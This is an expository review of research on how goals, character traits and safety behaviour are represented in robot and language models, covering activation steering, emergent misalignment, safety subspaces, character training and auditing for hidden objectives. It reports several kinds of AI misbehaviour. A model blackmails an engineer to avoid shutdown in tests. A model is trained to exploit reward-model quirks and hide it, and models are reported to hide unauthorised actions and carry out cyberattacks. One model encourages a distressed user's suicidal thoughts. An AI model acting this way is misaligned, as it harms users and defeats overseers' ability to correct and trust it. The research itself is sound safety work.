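π0.5's ten tasks shared a scene, and with the filler alone it completed the chosen one only 8 per cent of the time, so the added direction must have supplied most of the information about which one to do. Adding the direction for a different task produced the chosen one in only 2 of 150 episodes. This is good evidence that researchers can control an instructed goal by editing activations while most of the skill survives. The exception is OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images, instruction and actions in a single stack of layers.

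Grant and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of the test, which is that they supplied a goal where there was no instruction and did not try to override a competing one. Their edits were also, in effect, another way to give the model the instruction. They calculated each edit from the model's own activations when it received the true instruction in the same scene. In π0.5, the edit worked at layers 2 and 5 but not at layers 9 and 13, so it had to be made soon after the point where the instruction would have entered.

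The result also doesn't show that one general skill serves all the goals, because the model had already learned every task in the test. Grant and colleagues cite a finding from the same benchmark that success falls to about zero when the instruction is for a task the model wasn't trained on. This is what we would expect if each instruction selected a separately learned behavior.

Other researchers have steered how a robot does a task without changing the task. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports steering that preserved task performance in simulation and on a real robot. However, *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a trade-off between steering and task success when edits had a fixed strength, and reduced the trade-off by adjusting the edits as the robot moved.

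### A language model in a grid world

Language models are more likely to have a general skill, because people ask them to do so many different things. Arghal and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B's internal map, which helped to separate the model's mistaken beliefs from its goal. They also tested how consistently it pursued the goal it was given, using grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares with six densities of walls.

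The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open grids to 66.6 per cent on the most maze-like. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. A habit like the CoinRun agent's tendency to go right would have stopped working after these changes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every attempt. The model therefore does well by Armstrong's criterion, because it reached the same kind of outcome from many starting positions and adapted its route and actions to each grid.

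The model did not act on the goal alone. It again favoured useless keys in grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a key, and picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of attempts.

They also looked for the model's plans by training a small network to predict up to ten moves at once from the model's activations at three positions in the text. The network predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded before the model started reasoning, and 66.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded afterwards. Longer plans were easier to predict from the activations recorded before reasoning, but even then the network got the first five moves right in only 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would be right in 0.1 per cent of cases, but that is an easy standard to beat, because routes often continue in a straight line and a correct first move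 makes the next one easier to guess.

Reasoning had the opposite effect on the map, lowering a probe's accuracy at identifying squares from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing the grid towards representing its next action. If so, a researcher who looked for the goal's location only at the end of the reasoning could miss information the model had used earlier.

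Arghal and colleagues could redirect the model with activations from another grid only when they copied every layer at once. Copying a single layer failed in all 456 attempts, even at the positions of the altered squares. But copying every layer at the grid's positions is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, so its success is weak evidence about how the model stores the goal. The edits also changed the location of the goal square but not the instruction to reach it, so even a precise edit of this kind would have changed the model's belief about where the square was rather than its goal.

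Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to separate the same model's beliefs, values and choices in a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door. They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its situation. They then inferred a value *g* for each state from the model's choices, assuming that the probability of an action was proportional to e^*g* for the state it led to. The "belief-action gap" is the expected value of the best action minus that of the action the model took, both calculated from the estimated beliefs. If going up had an expected value of 0.8 and the model instead went left, which had an expected value of 0.5, the gap would be 0.3.

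In situations the probes had not been trained on, the average gap fell from 0.316 before reasoning to 0.199 afterwards. Reasoning therefore seems to bring the model's actions closer to its beliefs and values, although its estimated beliefs became less certain. However, the inferred values predicted only 29.2 per cent of new actions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, when guessing among four actions would give 25 per cent. A large gap could therefore mean that the model ignored its values, or that the researchers inferred its values incorrectly.

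Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When they gave the model reasoning text from a different decision, its forced choice followed the transplanted text, whereas the activation edits they tried had limited influence. But a passage of reasoning contains beliefs about the grid and often the chosen move, so transplanting it replaces much more than a goal.

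### Goals that combine

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give an account of goals that helps to distinguish an input that specifies a goal from one that only selects among fixed behaviours. They argue that goals direct rational behaviour and are compositional, meaning they combine with other representations in a regular way. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury can form the goal of running it uninjured. They will still train, but increase the distance gradually. If they then learn that stretching prevents injuries, they will start to stretch, even though their goal is the same.

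Combining goals is different from combining behaviours. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece on one side of its path. In another situation, it wants the big piece and a small pink piece on the other side. Averaging the two routes could send the rat straight to the big piece, missing both small ones. If the rat combines the goals before planning, it collects all three.

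A network that handles goals in this way must combine them before it selects its movements, and the part that selects the movements must be able to use combinations that did not occur in training. Grant and colleagues showed what happens when two tasks are blended too late by mixing a recording of another task into the last layers of π0.5's action expert. When the recording made up a quarter of the mixture, success at the instructed task fell from 97 to 54 per cent, but the robot followed the recorded task in only 11 per cent of episodes, so much of the drop came from damage rather than a switch to the other task.

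Blending instructions at an earlier stage can work better. Grant and colleagues describe a study by Quanyi Li of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in which mixing the activations of two instructions made the robot chain the two behaviours into a new task. This is some evidence of composition. But Li also found that π0 associated object names with the objects' locations in the demonstrations, so the goals combined more readily with each other than with new facts about the world.

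Psychologists distinguish goals from habits by changing an animal's situation and observing whether its behavior changes too. If an experimenter moves the water in a maze and a rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that the rat was pursuing water. The benchmark that moved objects is a similar test for robots, and π0.5 mostly failed it. But failure is ambiguous, because a robot might look for an object in its new place and still lack the skill to pick it up there.

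Because a goal has to combine with knowledge of the environment, even a cleanly separated goal input may contain some of that knowledge. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) represents a goal by the number of steps needed to reach it from each state. In a corridor of five squares with the goal at the fourth, the representation is (3, 2, 1, 0, 1). If the direct way back from the fifth square were blocked and the detour took six steps, the representation would become (3, 2, 1, 0, 6), although the goal would still be the same square. An approximate version of this representation raised the average success rate across 13 simulated tasks from 34 to 41 per cent. Someone could still swap one goal for another, but they would need to know how the environment worked to write the new one.

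Processing the goal separately for too long can also make agents less successful. On two of Park and colleagues' image-based puzzles, agents that processed the current image and the goal image together succeeded in 22 and 65 per cent of attempts, while agents that processed them separately and combined the results later never succeeded. Park and colleagues suspect that the encoder for the goal image needs access to the current state, perhaps because solving the puzzles requires a detailed comparison of the two.

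The way a goal is represented also limits which goals an agent can be given. Abel and Ho describe a proof that reward functions that depend only on the current state cannot capture every distinction between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Suppose an agent passes the same two junctions whichever way it turns, and has to turn the same way at both. Let the rewards for going left and right be *l*₁ and *r*₁ at the first junction and *l*₂ and *r*₂ at the second. The acceptable routes earn *l*₁ + *l*₂ and *r*₁ + *r*₂, and the unacceptable routes earn *l*₁ + *r*₂ and *r*₁ + *l*₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable routes cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. The instruction "turn the same way at both junctions" does express this goal. An agent that understands instructions may therefore accept goals that a simple planner's replaceable reward function cannot express.

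### Instructed goals and standing dispositions

A model that changes tasks on request has an instructed goal that is easy to replace. It may also have dispositions that training has fixed and that apply across tasks, including a tendency to follow instructions. Replacing the instruction relies on this tendency and does not change it.

Ordinary tests of skill can hide whether a model is following its instruction. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests small language models by giving them the same input with two instructions, one to do the usual task and the other to do something different. A model that gives the usual correct answer in the second case has ignored the instruction. For example, a model might be able to do the usual task 90 per cent of the time but follow instructions only 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise do the usual task. It would score 90 per cent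 with the usual instruction, because it would do the same task whether or not it followed the instruction. With the unusual instruction, it would still give the usual correct answer in 0.4 × 90 = 36 per cent of cases.

A model may also try to follow an instruction and fail, so a wrong answer does not show that it ignored the instruction. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a study of how language models represent instructions, therefore records separately whether an answer is of the right type, even if it is wrong. For example, a model that names the wrong city when asked for a country's capital counts as having followed the instruction.

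Reading the instructed goal from a model's activations does not reveal whether the model will pursue it. A model has to represent a request in order to refuse it, so a probe might find the same goal in an obedient model and a disobedient one. The two models might also switch between ordinary tasks equally well, and differ only when a request conflicted with something they had learned in training. π0.5 is a simple example. When it was told not to do a familiar task, the instruction was easy to read, but the model's tendency to do the task was stronger.

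A model's disposition to obey instructions may also change separately from its skill. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tests instruction following because further training on one kind of task may improve a model's performance on that task while making it less obedient elsewhere. Linear methods could read seven alignment-related concepts from models' activations, but the strength of the signal and the layers where it appeared varied by model and concept. The location of a model's current task representation is therefore a poor guide to where to look for its standing dispositions.

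## Character traits and safety behaviour in chat models

A chat model that flatters its users will usually do so whether they show it poems, business plans or code. Users do not have to ask for flattery, so the tendency must come from the model's weights. A lasting trait like this is closer to a final goal than an instruction is, though it need not aim at any particular outcome. Researchers can often detect and change such traits through a few directions in a model's activations, but they have had much less success finding weights that store them.

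### Finding a direction for a trait

The usual method compares a model's activations when it shows a trait with its activations when it doesn't. If a layer had only three activations, they might average (2, 5, 1) over many flattering answers and (2, 1, 3) over many frank answers to the same questions. The difference, (0, 4, −2), is the direction for flattery. An answer with activations (7, 4, 1) scores 0 × 7 + 4 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 14 and is probably flattering, while one with activations (7, 1, 4) scores −4. Adding the direction to the model's activations makes it more flattering, and subtracting it makes the model franker.

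Chen and colleagues used directions like this in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) for traits including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), researchers could use the directions to monitor a trait and to change how strongly a model showed it. The work also indicated that post-training shapes a model's character by pushing it along such directions, often in ways its developers did not expect.

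*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. The researchers asked three open models, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters, to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five prompts. The researchers used another model to discard answers that did not express the role, and averaged the activations over the rest. They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among roles.

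The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The model's ordinary character, the helpful assistant, was almost at the evaluators' end. On a scale from 0 to 1 that covered all the roles, it was 0.03 from that end, but on the other leading directions it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end. Lu and colleagues define the "Assistant Axis" as the ordinary assistant's average activations minus the average over all the roles.

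Steering along this axis changed how firmly the models kept to their usual character. When asked to act as a lawyer, an unsteered model typically offered legal advice but still described itself as a language model. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on the role completely, and steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The models also drifted along the axis without steering, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

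To prevent such drift, Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move along the axis, which had no effect while the model stayed within its normal range. The edit reduced the rate of harmful or bizarre answers without lowering the models' measured capabilities, so in this case changing a broad disposition left the skills intact. But the edit kept each model near a character that training had already given it. A harder test would be to give a model a different character while preserving its skills.

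### What steering can change

Steering works much better for some traits than for others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering a model with prompting it to behave in a certain way. Steering was much better than prompting at producing hallucination (confident invention), power seeking and sycophancy, and raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more. For professions such as doctor, and for individuals such as Marie Curie, steering did 40 to 60 points worse than prompting. To play Marie Curie well, a model must use facts about her, and pushing every activation in one direction seems to interfere with that.

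Sycophancy may be several traits rather than one. Researchers have found separate directions for agreeing with a user's mistake and for praising the user. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction that could usefully control whether two small models gave in when a user disputed their answers. It also describes earlier work that detected sycophancy in several kinds of activation but could steer it only through a few attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text.

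Very different directions can also have similar effects. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tested directions for general roles, with no training aimed at sycophancy, and found that some critical roles reduced it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports that directions for doubtful or scrutinising characters reduced sycophancy 68 to 98 per cent as much as a direction made specifically for that purpose, and kept the model accurate when the user was right. The two kinds of direction were largely unrelated geometrically. If the model stored its tendency to flatter in either one, it would be surprising for the other to work almost as well.

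Steering often has little effect on general ability, but researchers have usually measured this with exam questions. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), steering for several traits did not significantly change scores on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For hallucination and sycophancy, scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.64 across steering strengths. A steered model could keep its knowledge of chemistry and history but become worse at long tasks, which these questions do not test.

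### Narrow training that changes a model's character

Training can unintentionally move a model along such directions. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues investigated what had changed inside the model.

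They first showed that bad code was not necessary. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they collected 6,000 questions and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. They asked the trained models 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers had no such effect.

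Human texts include villains as well as decent people, and a language model that learns to predict both becomes able to imitate either. This is a reason to doubt Heylighen's expectation that learning from human texts would keep a model from proposing anything monstrous.

To find the change, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text, which gave them 2.1 million features, and then did the following:

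1. They measured how active each feature was on the 44 questions, before and after the bad training.
2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o to see whether it produced misaligned answers, and subtracted it from the misaligned models to see whether it suppressed them.
4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects and examined the texts that activated them.

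The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Most of the others related to sarcasm, satire or fiction. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also gave an early warning, because the feature was already more active when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, even though none of the model's answers to the 44 questions counted as misaligned.

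Wang and colleagues infer that GPT-4o learned many characters in pre-training, including bad ones. Making a bad character more prominent raises the probability of the wrong answers that the new training rewards, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely. Results from reinforcement learning support this. OpenAI's o3-mini became broadly misaligned even when its only training signal was a grader's score that favoured wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a set of example answers, so it could hardly have taught the model a new character in detail. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

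*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the inference more directly by identifying the relevant directions in a model before any harmful training and comparing their effects with those of random directions. It also cites the main finding of Soligo and colleagues' *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that models made misaligned in separate training runs represent misalignment with nearly the same direction. This similarity would be unlikely if each run had created the misaligned character from scratch.

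*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Misalignment training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction returned them almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of the features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

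### One feature or several

Wang and colleagues' more detailed measurements show that the toxic persona feature is more specific than a switch between good and bad values. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on different bad datasets also activated different combinations of the ten features, and no trained model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature.

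Their attempts to repair a misaligned model support the same conclusion. They took a GPT-4o made misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned. But after training, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had largely restored the model's general character but had not fully removed its habit of writing insecure code. Both a broad disposition and a local habit seem to have contributed to the model's behaviour, as Carlsmith would expect of a messy agent.

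There is little evidence on whether skills survive steering. Wang and colleagues limited the strength of their steering so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent, which rules out severe damage. But suggesting a bank robbery takes very little skill, and they did not test whether a model steered towards villainy could carry out a villain's plans as competently as the original model carried out helpful ones.

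### Looking for safety in the weights

If safe behaviour had its own region of a model's weights, developers could protect that region while training the model for new tasks. Several proposed defences assume something like this. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on five open Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

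They started from the change that alignment training had made to each model's weights,

Δ = *W*(aligned) − *W*(base),

and used a standard matrix method to rank the directions of this change by size. The largest directions are the obvious candidates for a safety region. They then trained the aligned models further, either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new change that lay along the candidate directions. If those directions were specific to safety, keeping them should preserve much of the effect of the harmful training and little of the effect of the mathematics training.

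The table shows results for two of the models when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the possible directions. Accuracy is the share of school mathematics problems the model solved after mathematics training. Harmfulness is the average rating, from 1 to 5, of its responses to harmful requests after harmful training.

| Part of the new training kept | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: accuracy | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: harmfulness | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 7B: harmfulness |
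|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| A random quarter | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.23 | 1.91 |
| The quarter most used by alignment | 0.53 | 1.80 | 0.24 | 2.34 |
| All | 0.61 | 2.09 | 0.30 | 3.41 |

In the Qwen model, the directions that alignment used most preserved 43 per cent of the improvement in mathematics and 46 per cent of the increase in harmfulness, while random directions preserved about 20 per cent of each. The alignment directions therefore had more influence than random ones, but their influence was about the same for mathematics and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect on behaviour.

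The Llama model fits this conclusion less well. Choosing the alignment directions instead of random ones raised the preserved share of the harm from 10 to 36 per cent, but raised the preserved share of the mathematics only from about 30 to 40 per cent. The accuracy figures are rounded too coarsely for the exact ratio to be reliable. Still, the alignment directions in that model may have affected harmfulness somewhat more than mathematics, though they clearly affected both.

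In another experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the alignment directions. This reduced both harmfulness and the benefit of the mathematics training. It reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the fall in harmfulness was not simply due to a general loss of ability.

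A safety region might also exist outside the largest alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how far the main directions of different training changes overlapped, on a scale from 0 (no shared directions) to 1 (one set contains the other). Alignment training makes a model safer and harmful training makes it less safe, so if both acted on a safety region, their changes should overlap more with each other than with the change from mathematics training. In every layer of every model, some other pair overlapped more than these two. The greatest overlap was between harmful and mathematics training, except in models that the researchers had trained only for safety, where it was between mathematics and safety training.

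The mathematics and harmful training both started from the finished aligned model and used the same settings, while the alignment training started from the base model and was a much larger process. The shared starting point and settings could explain some of the overlap between the mathematics and harmful training. The result for the safety-trained models is harder to explain this way, because the changes that overlapped most had different starting points.

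Finally, they compared the models' activations on mathematics problems with their activations on two sets of harmful prompts. The main directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main directions can miss a small difference that reliably separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose each prompt produces two activations. The first varies between −10 and 10 for both kinds of prompt, and the second is always 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The main direction is the same for both kinds, so the overlap is 1, but the second activation separates them perfectly.

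### A direction without weights of its own

Ponkshe and colleagues say that their results are compatible with the success of steering, and other researchers have also found directions that strongly affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. A very small network shows how both can be true. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two activations:

*h*₁ = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ and *h*₂ = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂.

Suppose that later layers use the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ to answer a mathematics question and the difference *h*₁ − *h*₂ to set the tone of the answer. If both inputs are 1, the activations are 4 and 3, so the sum is 7 and the difference is 1. Adding 1 to *h*₁ and subtracting 1 from *h*₂ leaves the sum at 7 and raises the difference to 3. Steering along this direction therefore changes the tone without affecting the mathematics.

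But none of the four weights affects only the tone. Changing the 3 to 0 makes the activations 1 and 3, which changes the sum to 4 and the difference to −2. Changing any of the other weights would also alter both the sum and the difference. An engineer therefore could not protect the tone by freezing some of the weights and training the rest on mathematics.

A coordinated change to several weights could still alter the tone alone. For example, raising the 3 to 4 and lowering the first weight of *h*₂ from 1 to 0 has the same effect on these inputs as steering did. Similarly, if a layer in a real model adds a fixed list of numbers to its activations, an engineer could permanently add a steering direction to that list. So the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues leave open the possibility of editing a trait through the weights, but they imply that ordinary training does not confine its changes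 in this way. Training on more mathematics adjusts all four weights to improve the sum, and nothing stops the difference from changing too. This may partly explain why even harmless further training can make a model less safe.

The example also leaves out most of what a real trait requires. A model needs mechanisms for working out when a character would be sarcastic or cruel, and for turning the character into suitable words about banks, medicines or cars. A steering direction can set the character without containing any of these mechanisms. Researchers also find the direction for one version of a model, at a particular layer. Ponkshe and colleagues point out that nobody has shown such directions to be stable when the model is trained further.

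Different kinds of harmful training may nevertheless change the weights in similar ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a 2025 study by Arturi and colleagues, in which different narrow tasks that cause emergent misalignment changed overlapping sets of directions in the weights. Ponkshe and colleagues found a large overlap between harmful training and mathematics training, so an overlap among harmful tasks would be evidence of a special region only if it were clearly greater than their overlap with harmless tasks.

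Developers might also create a separation that ordinary training does not produce. Anthropic has described a pre-training method that isolates hazardous knowledge in modules that developers can switch on or off. Isolating a model's values this way may be harder, since values affect almost everything it writes.

### How far character training carries over

If a single internal control governed a model's values, training it to behave well in one kind of situation should improve its behaviour in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that such improvement depends heavily on what the training examples contain. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests where it acted as an agent and could pursue its assigned goal unethically. In one test, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

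They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI did not take the unethical option, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses under extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI in the world, and removed the instructions before training. In the new responses, the AI still declined the unethical option but was more likely to reason about its values. Training on the best set of these responses cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and using almost three times as much data cut it to about 1 per cent.

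A dataset of very different situations did just as well with a twenty-eighth of the text. In each situation, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

The model trained on the advice also did best overall in a broad automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the tests did not improve results on separate assessments. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

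Narrow training on bad answers thus changed GPT-4o's whole character, while narrow training on good conduct left much of Claude's character unchanged. This may be because a model can fit its training examples either by becoming a different character or by learning a rule that applies only to similar cases. A helpful assistant would not normally give dangerous medical advice, so the bad answers are hard to explain without a change of character. Declining to blackmail someone fits many characters, including one that has merely learned to recognise this kind of test, but explaining why blackmail is wrong fits fewer of them. Kutasov and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, so this explanation remains a guess.

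They also improved behaviour without showing the model any examples of itself in conversation. They trained base models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, and then on a general set of conversations. A large collection that emphasised the stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about the constitution's values tended to blackmail less.

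These effects are large, but they do not show that character training generally carries over. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team at Anthropic wants its research to help explain such incidents and predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Developers would have less need for such predictions if they could reliably control a model's values.

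### A control for values, or values spread through knowledge

On one reading of the evidence, a few directions control a model's values. Researchers can use them to identify a model's character traits, sometimes before those traits show in its answers. Changing these directions alters behaviour across unrelated subjects, in some experiments with little loss of measured ability. The same directions appear in separately trained models. This is much closer to a separable goal component than anything researchers have found in the Sokoban network.

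The other reading is that the directions only select a character, and that the character's values are spread through everything the model knows about people and roles. Anthropic's *persona selection model* starts from the observation that AI assistants behave in human-like ways that their developers did not have to build in. For example, Claude once told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Lu and colleagues describe the assistant as a mix of many character types. When they ran answers from the chat version of Gemma through the base version, the main directions of variation among roles were nearly identical in both versions. Since both processed the same text, this shows that the base model could already distinguish the characters, but not that it tended to play the assistant.

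*Teaching Claude Why* provides the best support for this reading. Teaching a model stories about other AIs made it less likely to commit blackmail, which should not have happened if its values were a setting separate from its knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved significantly more when the test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thought and what they themselves thought. Developers had taught the models about a character with good values without fully getting them to adopt that character.

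The two readings are largely compatible. A theatre director can change a whole performance by telling an actor to play the villain, but only because the actor already knows what villains do. If models work similarly, choosing among familiar characters would be easy, and giving a model a goal that no familiar character has would be much harder. The directions researchers have found correspond to characters and traits that are common in human writing. None of these experiments involved installing a goal like Bostrom's desire to count grains of sand, so they give little support to the idea that the control could be set to any goal.

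It is also unclear whether the toxic persona feature represents the model's values or its belief about what sort of character is speaking. Editing the feature would change the model's conduct in both cases, since the model would imitate whatever character it took to be speaking. But if the feature represents a belief, the edit resembles moving the cheese signal in the maze network, and the model's disposition to continue a text in character would not change.

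Another possibility is that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to test this. Researchers would give a model harmful training while also training it to answer questionnaires as various other characters exactly as the base model did. They would then test it on characters and questions that were not in the training. If the assistant still turned harmful while the model portrayed everyone else as well as before, the assistant's character would have changed without the model losing its knowledge of people. If the assistant stayed benign, the change of character may depend on damaging that knowledge.

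## Hidden objectives and consistent preferences in language models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model with a hidden aim and asked teams of auditors to find it. The aim was much harder to notice than the misalignment of a chat model that suggests robbing a bank.

### A motive applied to new facts

The aim concerned reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Marks and colleagues generated many fictional documents describing 52 quirks that reward models supposedly have. One supposed quirk is that they score a recipe higher if it contains chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. The researchers trained a language model on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the quirks in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. They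 left the other five quirks out of this second stage, but the finished model exploited those too.

A model that had learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to show the other five quirks, which it had only read about. It seems to have learned a more general goal, roughly to do whatever reward models score highly, and applied it to everything it believed about them. This resembles Carlsmith's picture of a goal slot and a goal-pursuing engine, in which one goal can draw on a large body of knowledge.

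The motive's effects depended on the model's beliefs. The model put chocolate in recipes only because it had learned from the documents that reward models favor chocolate. If the documents had mentioned garlic instead, the same motive would have led it to add garlic. An engineer could therefore stop the model from adding chocolate by changing either its motive or its belief, but only changing the motive would change its goal.

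The transfer to new quirks is weaker evidence for a separable goal component than replacing one goal with another would be. All 52 quirks came from the same collection of documents, so a narrower rule, such as "do what those documents describe", would also have transferred. A stronger test would be to train the model to avoid the 47 behaviours and check whether it also began to avoid the other five. If it did, and could still answer questions about all 52, the training would have reversed the motive without removing the knowledge.

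Four teams audited the model without knowing its aim. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. The methods that worked included searching the training data and examining the model's activations with sparse autoencoders. Access beyond conversation helped a great deal, but the contest doesn't show that anyone could find the aim from the network alone, because every team with the weights also had the data. An autoencoder feature that responds to the quirks of reward models would also be ambiguous evidence of the aim, because a model trained on the documents would need to represent the quirks even if it had no inclination to exploit them.

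### Utility functions fitted to forced choices

Marks and colleagues had installed the aim their auditors were looking for. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values that developers had not deliberately given their models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question several times and in both orders to estimate the probability of each choice.

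They then fitted a utility function to the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and the model should prefer *x* to *y* with probability

Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose that the average utility of a kayak is 1 and that of a horse is 0. If both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84 per cent of the time. If both are 2, it should do so only 69 per cent of the time, because the utilities overlap more. Brown and Young summarised the choices of their maze agents with similar scores.

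No utility function can fit the preferences of a model that prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like this. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Utility functions fitted to the models' choices also predicted those choices more accurately in larger models.

Larger models were more consistent in other ways too. The utility they assigned to a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option to which they assigned the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities therefore did not predict a large minority of answers,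 even though these were only statements about what the model would do.

More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. Someone who rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis might instead think that intelligence pushes minds towards the same values, but similarity among models with similar training is no evidence against the thesis. The similarity does suggest that developers who follow the usual methods will produce a much narrower range of values than the thesis allows.

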